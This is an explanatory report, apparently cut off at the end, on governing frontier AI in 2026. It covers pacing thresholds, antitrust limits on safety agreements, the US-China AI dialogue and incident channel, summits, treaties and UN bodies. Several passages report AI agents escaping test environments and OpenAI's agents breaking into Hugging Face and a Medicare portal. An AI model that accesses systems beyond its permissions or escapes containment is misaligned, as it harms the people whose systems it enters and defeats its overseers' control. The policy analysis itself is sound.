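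On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed something closer to a joint commitment in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would adopt common capability thresholds and show that their safeguards are good enough before crossing each one. Altman and Brockman cited the competitive disadvantage of OpenAI's September pause as a reason for shared standards.

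Such thresholds need a common measure of capability. OpenAI suggests starting with *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text, and combining it with other tests. A model gives each token of the text a probability, pᵢ, before seeing it. Over N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

A perplexity of 5 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between developers, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). One reason is that developers cut text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give a passage the same total probability, e⁻⁴⁰⁰, so neither predicts it better. If one cuts the passage into 200 tokens and the other into 250, their perplexities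 are e² (about 7.4) and e¹·⁶ (about 5.0), respectively.

Developers could correct for this by measuring per character. Pachocki's more serious concession is that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become considerably more dangerous without crossing a threshold. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's published values, which come from its internal code.

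### Competition law

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing or a bare agreement among rivals to produce less, as illegal whatever their purpose or effect. They judge most others by the *rule of reason*, weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

Suppose three developers discover that their agents sometimes escape from test environments. They could respond with any of these agreements:

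| Agreement | How a court might see it |
|---|---|
| All use the same escape test and exchange results and fixes, but each decides alone when to release | Joint safety work, probably lawful |
| Nobody releases a model that escapes in more than 1 of 1,000 test runs | A safety standard that may also delay products, open to dispute |
| Nobody releases a new model before 1 March | A limit on output, possibly illegal without further inquiry |

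The first agreement resembles the exchange of technical data on cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that the two federal competition authorities, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of this kind was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Customers lose nothing, since the companies still compete on price, quality and speed. The third agreement removes one of the main things they compete on. A developer that fixed its agents by January would have to hold back a safe product for two months.

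A good motive may not make the third agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the claim that competition itself was the danger. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* therefore warns that a court would view a promise to slow down together very differently from a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable.

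The second agreement divides experts. John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the consumer group Public Knowledge, told Clubic that the developers had trapped themselves by talking about slowing down. He said they could have emphasised joint safety protocols and treated later releases as a by-product. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements that prevent a catastrophe increase output in the long run, and that the law protects restrictions needed for a legitimate joint project.

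Customers may also sue developers that agree to slow down. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, four subscribers have filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google. They claim that an agreement to slow down makes paid subscriptions less valuable, and that the coordination began with the July letter. If employees signed the letter only as individuals, it is weak evidence of an agreement between the companies.

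The damages could still be large. If 50 million people pay $20 a month, and a court finds that a three-month delay made the service worth a tenth less to them over that period, their loss is $300 million. American law triples the damages to $900 million, and any one of the companies could have to pay the whole amount.

Existing exemptions from US antitrust law cover only some agreements among AI developers. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must judge joint research by the rule of reason, which weighs its benefits against its harm to competition. Companies that notify the authorities of their joint research pay single damages instead of triple if they lose a lawsuit. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a letter stating whether it intends to sue. They can lobby together for a law that slows AI development across the industry, because American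 courts protect joint petitions to government. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can sponsor voluntary agreements for national defence and give participants a defence against antitrust claims.

Article 101 of the European Union's founding treaty allows agreements that restrict competition if they bring technical or economic progress, consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restriction is indispensable and some competition remains. A separate regulation exempts joint research by competitors with a combined market share of up to 25%, but not agreements to limit output.

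European law can also prohibit an agreement that looks responsible. In 2021 the European Commission fined German carmakers about $1 billion. They had lawfully worked together on cleaning exhaust gases, but then agreed not to clean them better than the law required. AI developers could make the same mistake if they treated a common safety standard as a maximum. A standard is easier to defend if every company stays free to exceed it.

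American officials have commented on the matter but not settled it. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads the antitrust division, suggested that existing law leaves room for safety work and offered a meeting to any developer with a concrete concern. His division was considering new guidance in September. According to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, officials withdrew the general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026.

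The developers disagree about whether they need a waiver and how broad it should be. Amodei asked for a narrow one. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that Chris Lehane of OpenAI said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could cooperate on safety without a waiver, and that they were planning an industry standards body. In October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. These positions are compatible if Lehane meant the first agreement in the table and the companies' request concerned the third.

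### Whether a few leading firms are enough

David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down without an exemption or a regulator. In a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes at length, he wrote that the two companies are the frontier and can slow down whenever they like. He argued that liability for damage and customers' dislike of unpredictable products already give them reason to. He has a point about accidents inside the leading companies. OpenAI could have prevented the Hugging Face attack by containing its own agents, whatever anyone else did.

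Sacks's argument is weaker where one developer loses business to another by being cautious, as Google's autumn releases suggest. He also assumes that Anthropic and OpenAI are so far ahead that competitors don't matter. Amodei, who knows at least Anthropic's position, estimates that the gaps between American developers are a few months.

Many of Amodei's critics think his plan would protect the companies that are already ahead. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports this concern among members of Congress, regulators and smaller technology companies. How justified the concern is depends on the type of rule. Delaying the most capable models burdens the leaders and lets followers catch up, whereas fixed costs weigh more heavily on smaller companies and help the leaders stay ahead. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says that Anthropic is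 paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Few start-ups could afford $200 million a year. Amodei would apply his rules only to developers at or near the frontier, which would exempt most small companies until they become serious competitors.

Leading companies could also shape tests to suit their own models, or choose friendly evaluators. The American Conservative notes that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, is partly funded by Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Such ties are a good reason for developers not to be the only ones choosing auditors. They do not show that METR's findings are biased, and its report on OpenAI's agents was unflattering to the industry.

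Excluding Chinese developers does more to limit what the leading firms can achieve. Amodei's plan would slow American companies while tightening controls on chips and distillation to keep China behind, which gives Chinese developers little reason to cooperate. China Daily commented that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global." The plan also works poorly for developers of open-weight models, because an embedded evaluator can watch a company train a model, but nobody can supervise the people who download and modify it afterwards.

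Amodei wrote in September that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. He also puts the American lead over China at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. The six weeks Anthropic has already given up are between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. American developers acting alone would use up their whole lead before gaining the time he wants, unless export controls lengthened the lead or Chinese developers also slowed down.

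## Negotiating between the United States and China

Companies cannot bargain over chip exports or military AI, so a slowdown that included Chinese developers would depend on the US and Chinese governments. By late November 2026 the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to warn each other of incidents, but they had not agreed to restrict what developers may train.

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese delegation complained about American technology restrictions, and they issued no joint statement. There was no second round under President Biden, but he and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, Xi listed AI among the subjects on which the two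 countries could work together. The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025) found it unclear how the White House had responded.

### The Beijing summit in May

During Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, Bessent told CNBC that the delegations were discussing guardrails for AI. He said they would set up a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). A few days later, Beijing confirmed that the countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, 2026).

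The official American list of results, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year of farm goods but does not mention AI, although Beijing confirmed a dialogue on it. Such mismatches are common after Trump-Xi meetings. On trade, Gabriel Wildau, an analyst quoted in Michigan Public's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026), noted that China had not confirmed the $17 billion.

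### The Washington summit in September

Between the two summits, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and preparations came to focus mainly on an incident channel. Bessent worked on the channel with Chinese officials the weekend before Xi's state visit. According to the Arabic news site Arab48, he said they had discussed uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state actors.

The White House then published the US government's account, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Xinhua published the Chinese government's, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The US account's wording on AI appears in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

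| Subject | White House fact sheet | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| What the channel is for | SI incidents | AI incidents |
| Renaming the technology | Both countries agreed to use "super intelligence" | No mention |

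Trump prefers the new term because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The difference in terms is harmless as long as both governments mean the same systems. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not superintelligent as researchers use the word, so a government that wanted to avoid reporting such an attack could argue that it was not an SI incident. The officials who write the rules for the channel could prevent this by agreeing on a definition in both languages.

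Neither text names the officials who will run the channel or the events that would require its use. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, also found it unclear what kind of notice each side would give. The Chinese text adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. This could matter for AI too, because a military commander may be the first to see an intrusion and wonder who ordered it.

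### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November, 46 days after the White House announced the channel, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the two sides were still establishing it. He expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and warned that they "should harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as saying that the dialogue itself had begun.

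Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Reports soon followed that they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. The phrase comes from Trump, who told NBC that "we think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails", but that he and Xi "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

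The official accounts available by 20 November do not confirm such an agreement. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026) cites the Chinese readout, in which Xi called for stronger communication and coordination to prevent safety risks and keep AI under human control. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times uses nearly the same words in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Neither article mentions guardrails. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* adds that, in the Chinese account, both sides pledged greater cooperation on AI, but the White House had not yet published a readout when the article appeared. Trump was probably describing a shared attitude rather than a negotiated text.

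Bessent's claim about military AI also rests on American statements alone. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This would go well beyond the 2024 nuclear statement. But the Chinese readout refers only to human control in general, and the word "major" is vague. A ship's defences may have to fire at an incoming missile within seconds, and two governments could easily disagree about whether the officer who switched the system on was involved in the decision.

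It is also hard to tell which meeting was the November session of the dialogue. The Korea Times took the September announcement to refer to the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, and press accounts of that meeting describe no separate working session on AI. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported on the day of the meeting that officials still had to settle the details of the channel and should do so within days. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, their fourth meeting of the year.

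By late November, the status of each subject was as follows:

| Subject | Status |
|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | In both governments' September texts |
| Incident channel | In both September texts, with the details still open |
| Minimum guardrails | Trump's claim |
| Humans in all military decisions that use AI | Bessent's claim |
| Exchange of testing practice | Bessent expects it |
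| Protocol against misuse by non-state actors | Bessent announced it in May, with no text since |
| Slower development or a cap on training | Neither government has accepted it |

### Making the incident channel work

The governments first have to choose what triggers a notice. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, suggests an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. OpenAI's intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal would clearly meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's.

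A low threshold would produce many trivial notices but would also give officials practice. A high one might leave the line unused for years, and nobody would know whether it worked. The governments could avoid this choice by having technical staff exchange routine notices and alert the leaders only to serious incidents. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, cites an incident affecting nuclear command systems as one that should reach the leaders quickly.

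Triolo also points out that the channel depends on domestic reporting rules. Since November 2025, China has required operators of computer networks to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, while the United States still relies on California's law.

Without good domestic reporting, a channel could even mislead. To use invented numbers, suppose Chinese officials discover an American AI agent in a power company's computers and think it equally likely that the intrusion was deliberate or accidental. They believe that Washington would send a notice after 90% of accidents, and would falsely claim an accident after 30% of deliberate attacks. A notice lowers their estimate of the probability that the intrusion was deliberate from 50% to 25%. If no notice comes, their estimate rises to 88%, because they expect that Washington would have reported an accident.

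But Washington may be silent because the developer has not noticed what its agent did. OpenAI took nine days to identify its own agents after the attack on Hugging Face began. If developers miss half of their accidents, Washington can send notices after only 45% of them, and the probability that an incident without a notice was a deliberate attack is 56%. Officials who assumed better monitoring would be far too confident that they were under attack. The two governments should therefore tell each other how well their developers monitor agents, and the channel should let either side ask about an incident without waiting for a notice.

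### Chip controls as an obstacle and a bargaining item

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in foreign data centres. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. It requires licences to ship these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. According to the White House, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on chips it had rented in Thailand.

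China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures if Washington pressed ahead. China could, for example, resume its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which it had suspended until later in November. A wider trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.

Washington has already used export controls in a trade. In October 2025 it agreed to pause the expansion of its control list, and China agreed to pause new restrictions on processed rare earths for a year. Neither side asked for anything on AI safety, as far as the public terms show. American negotiators who wanted a limit on AI development could offer chips in exchange. Trump has suggested on Fox News that Nvidia might sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced.

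That offer would be worth much less than the same sale today. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide is growing 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, a given shipment of Blackwells will make up about a sixth as large a share of world sales in two years as it does now, and about a sixteenth in three. But selling sooner is risky because the United States could not take the chips back if China later abandoned the limit. It would therefore have to deliver them in stages while China complied.

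China also has to guess who speaks for the administration. Bessent complained in November that the Commerce Department was slow to restrict exports of certain Nvidia chips, while Trump told reporters that "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there". Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, advised Beijing to negotiate with the friendly members of Trump's team and hold off on new mineral controls. This advice is reasonable for calming a trade dispute, but a promise from one part of a divided administration is a weak basis for a limit on AI.

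### Accusations of copying

Michael Kratsios, who advises Trump on science, alleged in a White House memo before the May summit that Chinese organisations were running "industrial-scale" operations to steal American companies' most advanced AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive later resigned, shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, over an alleged relationship with a woman whom US security services suspect of spying. China's foreign ministry calls the spying accusation groundless.

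These accusations make it hard for an American official to defend any exchange that involves access to models. They are less of a problem for the channel, because a warning about an agent's behaviour need not reveal how it was trained. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful when tensions are high, but that its survival depends on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

As in Gan's model, an American slowdown would also slow developers who copy American models, so the United States would lose less of its lead than people fear. Few in Washington draw this conclusion, perhaps because the evidence of copying also shows that Chinese companies benefit from American spending. Slowing down and protecting against copying also conflict, since better protection makes Chinese progress less dependent on American progress.

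### The fear of being stuck in second place

In May Bessent called it "of utmost importance" that the United States stay ahead of China, and attributed Beijing's interest in discussing guardrails to the American lead. In June he described China getting ahead as America's biggest risk in AI (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn*, 2026). If China is willing to negotiate because of the American lead, Washington has a reason to extend that lead before negotiating, and Beijing has a reason to delay binding commitments until the gap narrows. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, observes that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

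Suppose Chinese developers are seven months behind American ones and both countries stop frontier training for a year. China will still be seven months behind at the end, so it will have accepted second place for the length of the pause. Suppose instead that during that year both countries may train models only up to the level the best American ones have already reached. Chinese developers will reach that level in about seven months, and the United States will have no lead for the remaining five. Chinese officials therefore have good reason to reject the pause, and American officials have good reason to reject the cap.

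A deal would therefore have to compensate the side that gives up more with something besides the limit itself. The United States might accept a common ceiling in return for intrusive inspections in China, or China might accept a freeze in return for chips. Neither government has publicly offered such an exchange, and neither has taken up detailed proposals such as *AI 2040: Plan A*.

### Politics after the midterm elections

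Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, and the new members take office in January. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told The Straits Times that Democrats were signalling they would press the administration to enforce or reinstate strict controls on advanced chips. Democrats had warned in September against loosening the rules. Many Republicans agree. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America the superhero and China the "supervillain" of the AI contest.

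Trump has incentives to focus on easier subjects than AI. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen, a partner at the consultancy The Asia Group, says that farm trade is simpler to advance than AI or chips and could help Trump in agricultural states, where his party had just lost ground. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University in Shanghai was somewhat reassured by Trump's tone in Shenzhen, which he took as a sign that the elections had not changed Trump's basic approach to China.

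The president can run an incident channel without new legislation, so it can continue even if Congress is hostile. A treaty limiting AI development would need the support of two thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all of them voted. Trump could accept a limit without a treaty, but he leaves office in January 2029, and his successor could drop it immediately. A Chinese negotiator has to consider this before accepting restrictions whose benefits would take years to appear.

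### Where the two governments stand on slowing down

Trump has repeatedly rejected pacing. Before the September summit he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and he had dismissed warnings of catastrophe as a "hoax", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. At the time of the summit he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails, The Straits Times reported. In November he told the APEC meeting that AI was almost entirely positive but that people had to be careful with it, and that his government would not let "globalist" regulation stifle it. This position leaves room for warnings and shared tests, but not for a joint cap.

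Xi told Trump at the White House that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control and make it serve people's well-being. He did not propose slower development there, and accounts of his remarks in Shenzhen contain no such proposal. China's government is also promoting rapid adoption of AI. In August 2025 the State Council set a target for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027. Rapid adoption does not strictly require training ever more capable models, but a government with that target will not welcome a rule that looks like a restriction on its industry.

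China's main objections concern who would write the rules and who would bear the burden. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China claimed an equal right for all countries to develop AI, and opposed exclusive groups and technological barriers that obstruct others. Amodei's pacing plan conflicts with both principles, because democracies would agree on limits first while tightening chip controls on China. The objection to that sequence is strong, but it would be weaker against a limit that China helped write and that applied equally to both countries. China has not said publicly whether it would accept such a limit.

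### What unofficial dialogues have produced

Researchers and former officials from the two countries can discuss subjects that their governments avoid, because nothing they say is binding. In 2023, staff from OpenAI and Anthropic met Chinese experts twice in Geneva, as the Financial Times later revealed. Brookings and Tsinghua University began a longer series of meetings in 2019 and used it to develop a shared glossary of AI terms. The dispute over "super intelligence" shows why such a glossary can be useful.

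The most specific proposals have come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together senior scientists including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and helping to develop weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September, they called for research on verification and for governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies. They met again in Shanghai in July 2025 and asked developers to show that their most capable systems would remain under human control.

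No government has adopted the red lines. Official language has moved closer to the scientists' in places. Xi now asks for human control, and both governments want an incident channel, though OpenAI's break-ins explain the interest in a channel at least as well as the dialogues do. The more modest effect of the dialogues is that when officials need a definition of an incident or a list of dangerous capabilities, people on both sides have already drafted one together and know whom to call.

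Participants in such meetings are also a selected group. Scientists who attend a conference on AI catastrophe are more worried than most of their colleagues, and Chinese participants usually need at least tacit official approval to attend. Their agreement is good evidence that a common text is possible, but not that either government would sign it.

### Whether the talks matter

Supporters of the talks can point out that the Geneva meeting of 2024 had no successor, whereas the 2026 agreement provides for a channel to be built and a series of summits at which each leader can ask about any delay. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing told ABC News (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026) that working-level contacts could make stability more durable than personal diplomacy alone would. McGuire thinks the September results may be close to the most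 the relationship allows, but that dialogue can still help each government understand the risks and build confidence.

The Cold War offers some evidence that rival governments can set up part of what an agreement needs before they are willing to make one. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other of nuclear accidents, and in 1972 they signed their first agreement to limit strategic weapons. The hotline did not cause the later treaties, because both governments had come to want limits for other reasons.

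Sceptics have better evidence from US-China relations themselves. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his US counterpart. In July 2024 Beijing suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. An AI channel could fail in the same way during a crisis, when it would be needed most. Zhu Feng, a scholar at Nanjing University, said after the Shenzhen meeting that the summit would not alter America's choice to compete strategically with China, and warned against "excessive illusions".

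The evidence up to late November supports the sceptics' view of limits on development, which the two governments have not begun to negotiate. The channel is harder to judge. It requires little of either government and might prevent a serious mistake, but two months after the leaders announced it, it still had no definition of an incident and no named contacts. Officials could settle both before Miami without resolving the dispute over chips. A test call in which each side reported an invented incident would show more about the channel's value than another statement by the leaders.

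## Using summits, treaties and the United Nations

The United States and China can set up an incident channel on their own, but a limit on AI development that has to last five years or more would also need most other governments to take part, and they negotiate in wider forums.

Summits, treaties and the United Nations differ mainly in what they can make a government do. A summit declaration has no legal force. A treaty binds only the states that ratify (formally accept) it, usually some time after signing. United Nations General Assembly resolutions are recommendations to the 193 member states. The UN Security Council can issue orders that bind all of them, but any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto an order.

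### The summits from Bletchley to Delhi

Britain invited about 150 people to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023. In the Bletchley Declaration, published on the opening day, governments acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, whether or not anyone intended it. Kerry and colleagues note that China signed this declaration but not the one at the next summit, in Seoul.

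| Summit | Who endorsed the joint text | Who stayed out | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | No leading AI power | Severe risks from frontier AI |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | China | Safety, innovation and inclusion |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries | United States, United Kingdom | Access, jobs and energy use |
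| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries at first | No leading AI power | Development and economic benefits |

The ministers in Seoul made the most specific promise. They agreed to work on common thresholds, the points at which a model would pose a severe risk without adequate safeguards, for example by helping someone make a chemical weapon. They planned to discuss proposals before the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contained no thresholds.

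The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration for nearly opposite reasons. Vice-President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation and said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The British government complained that the text was unclear about global governance and avoided the harder questions of national security. Both countries signed the Delhi declaration, which listed voluntary initiatives and called for no restrictions. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation in Delhi, said there that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

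The subject of the summits changed because hosts want investment and most of the countries that joined after Bletchley have no frontier developer to regulate. Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London, observes that many developing countries put access to computing, data and infrastructure ahead of writing their own rules. Their priorities are reasonable, but a text that 86 governments can sign is unlikely to contain anything that would slow a developer down.

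The first two summits produced the most useful results for frontier AI: the network of safety institutes, the International AI Safety Report and the companies' promise to publish safety frameworks. All three have continued without much help from later summits. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first binding treaty on AI. Under the text that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius, each party must take measures to

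- keep AI systems consistent with its human rights obligations
- protect elections, courts and other democratic institutions
- ensure transparency and oversight
- hold someone accountable for harm

These duties apply directly to public authorities and to companies acting for them. Each party must also address risks from other companies, but it may choose how and must declare its choice. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists the declarations. Norway will apply the treaty's principles to private companies, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures".

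The convention has wide exemptions. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, although those activities must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence at all. It also does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

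For frontier AI, the research exemption matters most because developers train models before releasing them. The exception for testing might cover an incident like OpenAI's Medicare breach, since people have a right to privacy. But the convention gives no basis for capping training compute.

Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, quoted in SecurityWeek, considers the AI convention's principles so broad and "fraught with caveats" that courts may be unable to enforce them. Defenders can answer that framework treaties often begin with broad principles. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer set no limits on any chemical; governments added limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. The AI convention's preamble also allows for further instruments on specific issues. A protocol on frontier models is therefore possible, though it would bind only the states that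 joined it.

Even the framework had only 21 signatories in June, according to the Council of Europe (2026), far fewer than the 82 that Kerry and colleagues reported in 2025. The 21 are the EU, 15 of the Council's member states, and Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. China has not signed. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, and the Dutch Treaty Database showed no other ratification in late October.

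The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, according to Eunews. It then enters into force on the first day of the month following a three-month wait. The EU's ratification counts as one of the five, but the EU is not a member state, so at least four more parties must ratify, including three member states. If all four did so on 10 December 2026, the convention would apply from 1 April 2027.

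### What the United Nations can do

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any country. They review research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI, and write a summary report for the UN each year that does not prescribe policy. Governments, companies and researchers discuss the report at the dialogue's annual meeting. The General Assembly scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The chairs summarise the discussion, so governments do not have to negotiate a joint text.

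The General Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, which left them less than five months before the Geneva meeting. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the United States called the panel an overreach. American opposition matters because the panel has no power to demand information, and American companies hold much of the evidence about frontier models.

The UN's members have also turned down proposals for a larger role. A UN advisory body suggested a new office to coordinate AI standards and a fund, run by the UN Secretariat, to help poorer countries use AI, but the General Assembly adopted neither, according to Kerry and colleagues. Chatham House doubts that the UN could do much more, because the organization lacks the speed and technical skill to keep up with the technology, and seeking consensus tends to weaken its agreements.

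On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei warned the UN Security Council about the risks of AI in a briefing, the Associated Press reported. The briefing obliged nobody to act, but the Council can impose obligations on states. In 2004, in Resolution 1540, it ordered every state to adopt laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors. It could similarly order every state to license large training runs or protect model weights.

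A Security Council order on AI would cover every UN member immediately, whereas a treaty gains parties one at a time. The order would need nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto. The Council could therefore extend a bargain between the United States and China to the rest of the world if Russia, France and Britain did not veto it, but it could not impose one on either power. Many governments took years to pass the laws that Resolution 1540 required, so an order on AI would also take a long time to change what happens in their data centres.

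### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos, as Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam followed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, WAICO had 38 founding members.

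China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The Russian business site Klerk reports that its tasks include exchanging experience and technology, aligning national strategies, running joint research and education projects, and bringing AI into industry and medicine, but none of these would restrict a developer.

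WAICO is still being set up. On 9 November a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that China had been the first to ratify the agreement and was working to get the organisation running, Xinhua reported. The Russian government accepted the agreement later that month, according to the broadcaster Vesti. Klerk gives 26 November as the starting date of both the agreement and the Russian decree accepting it, so it is uncertain whether the organisation legally exists yet.

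No G7 or EU country was among WAICO's first 29 signatories, according to The Business Times' *Waico*. Beijing has invited the European Commission to join, according to a Brussels report relayed by the Azerbaijani newspaper Zerkalo, and its ambassador in Washington publicly urged the United States to join shortly before the Shenzhen summit. According to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*, observers see WAICO as a competitor to Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure AI and chip supply chains. The EU has already joined Pax Silica.

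WAICO could still help monitor a limit on frontier AI. Indonesia, for example, is a founding member and one of the five countries where the United States now requires licences to ship advanced chips to Chinese-owned data centres. If China and the United States agreed on a limit, China could use WAICO to persuade such countries to report what runs in their data centres. Without such an agreement, the more likely result is two groups of countries with separate standards and suppliers.

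### Borrowing from the IPCC, the IAEA and CERN

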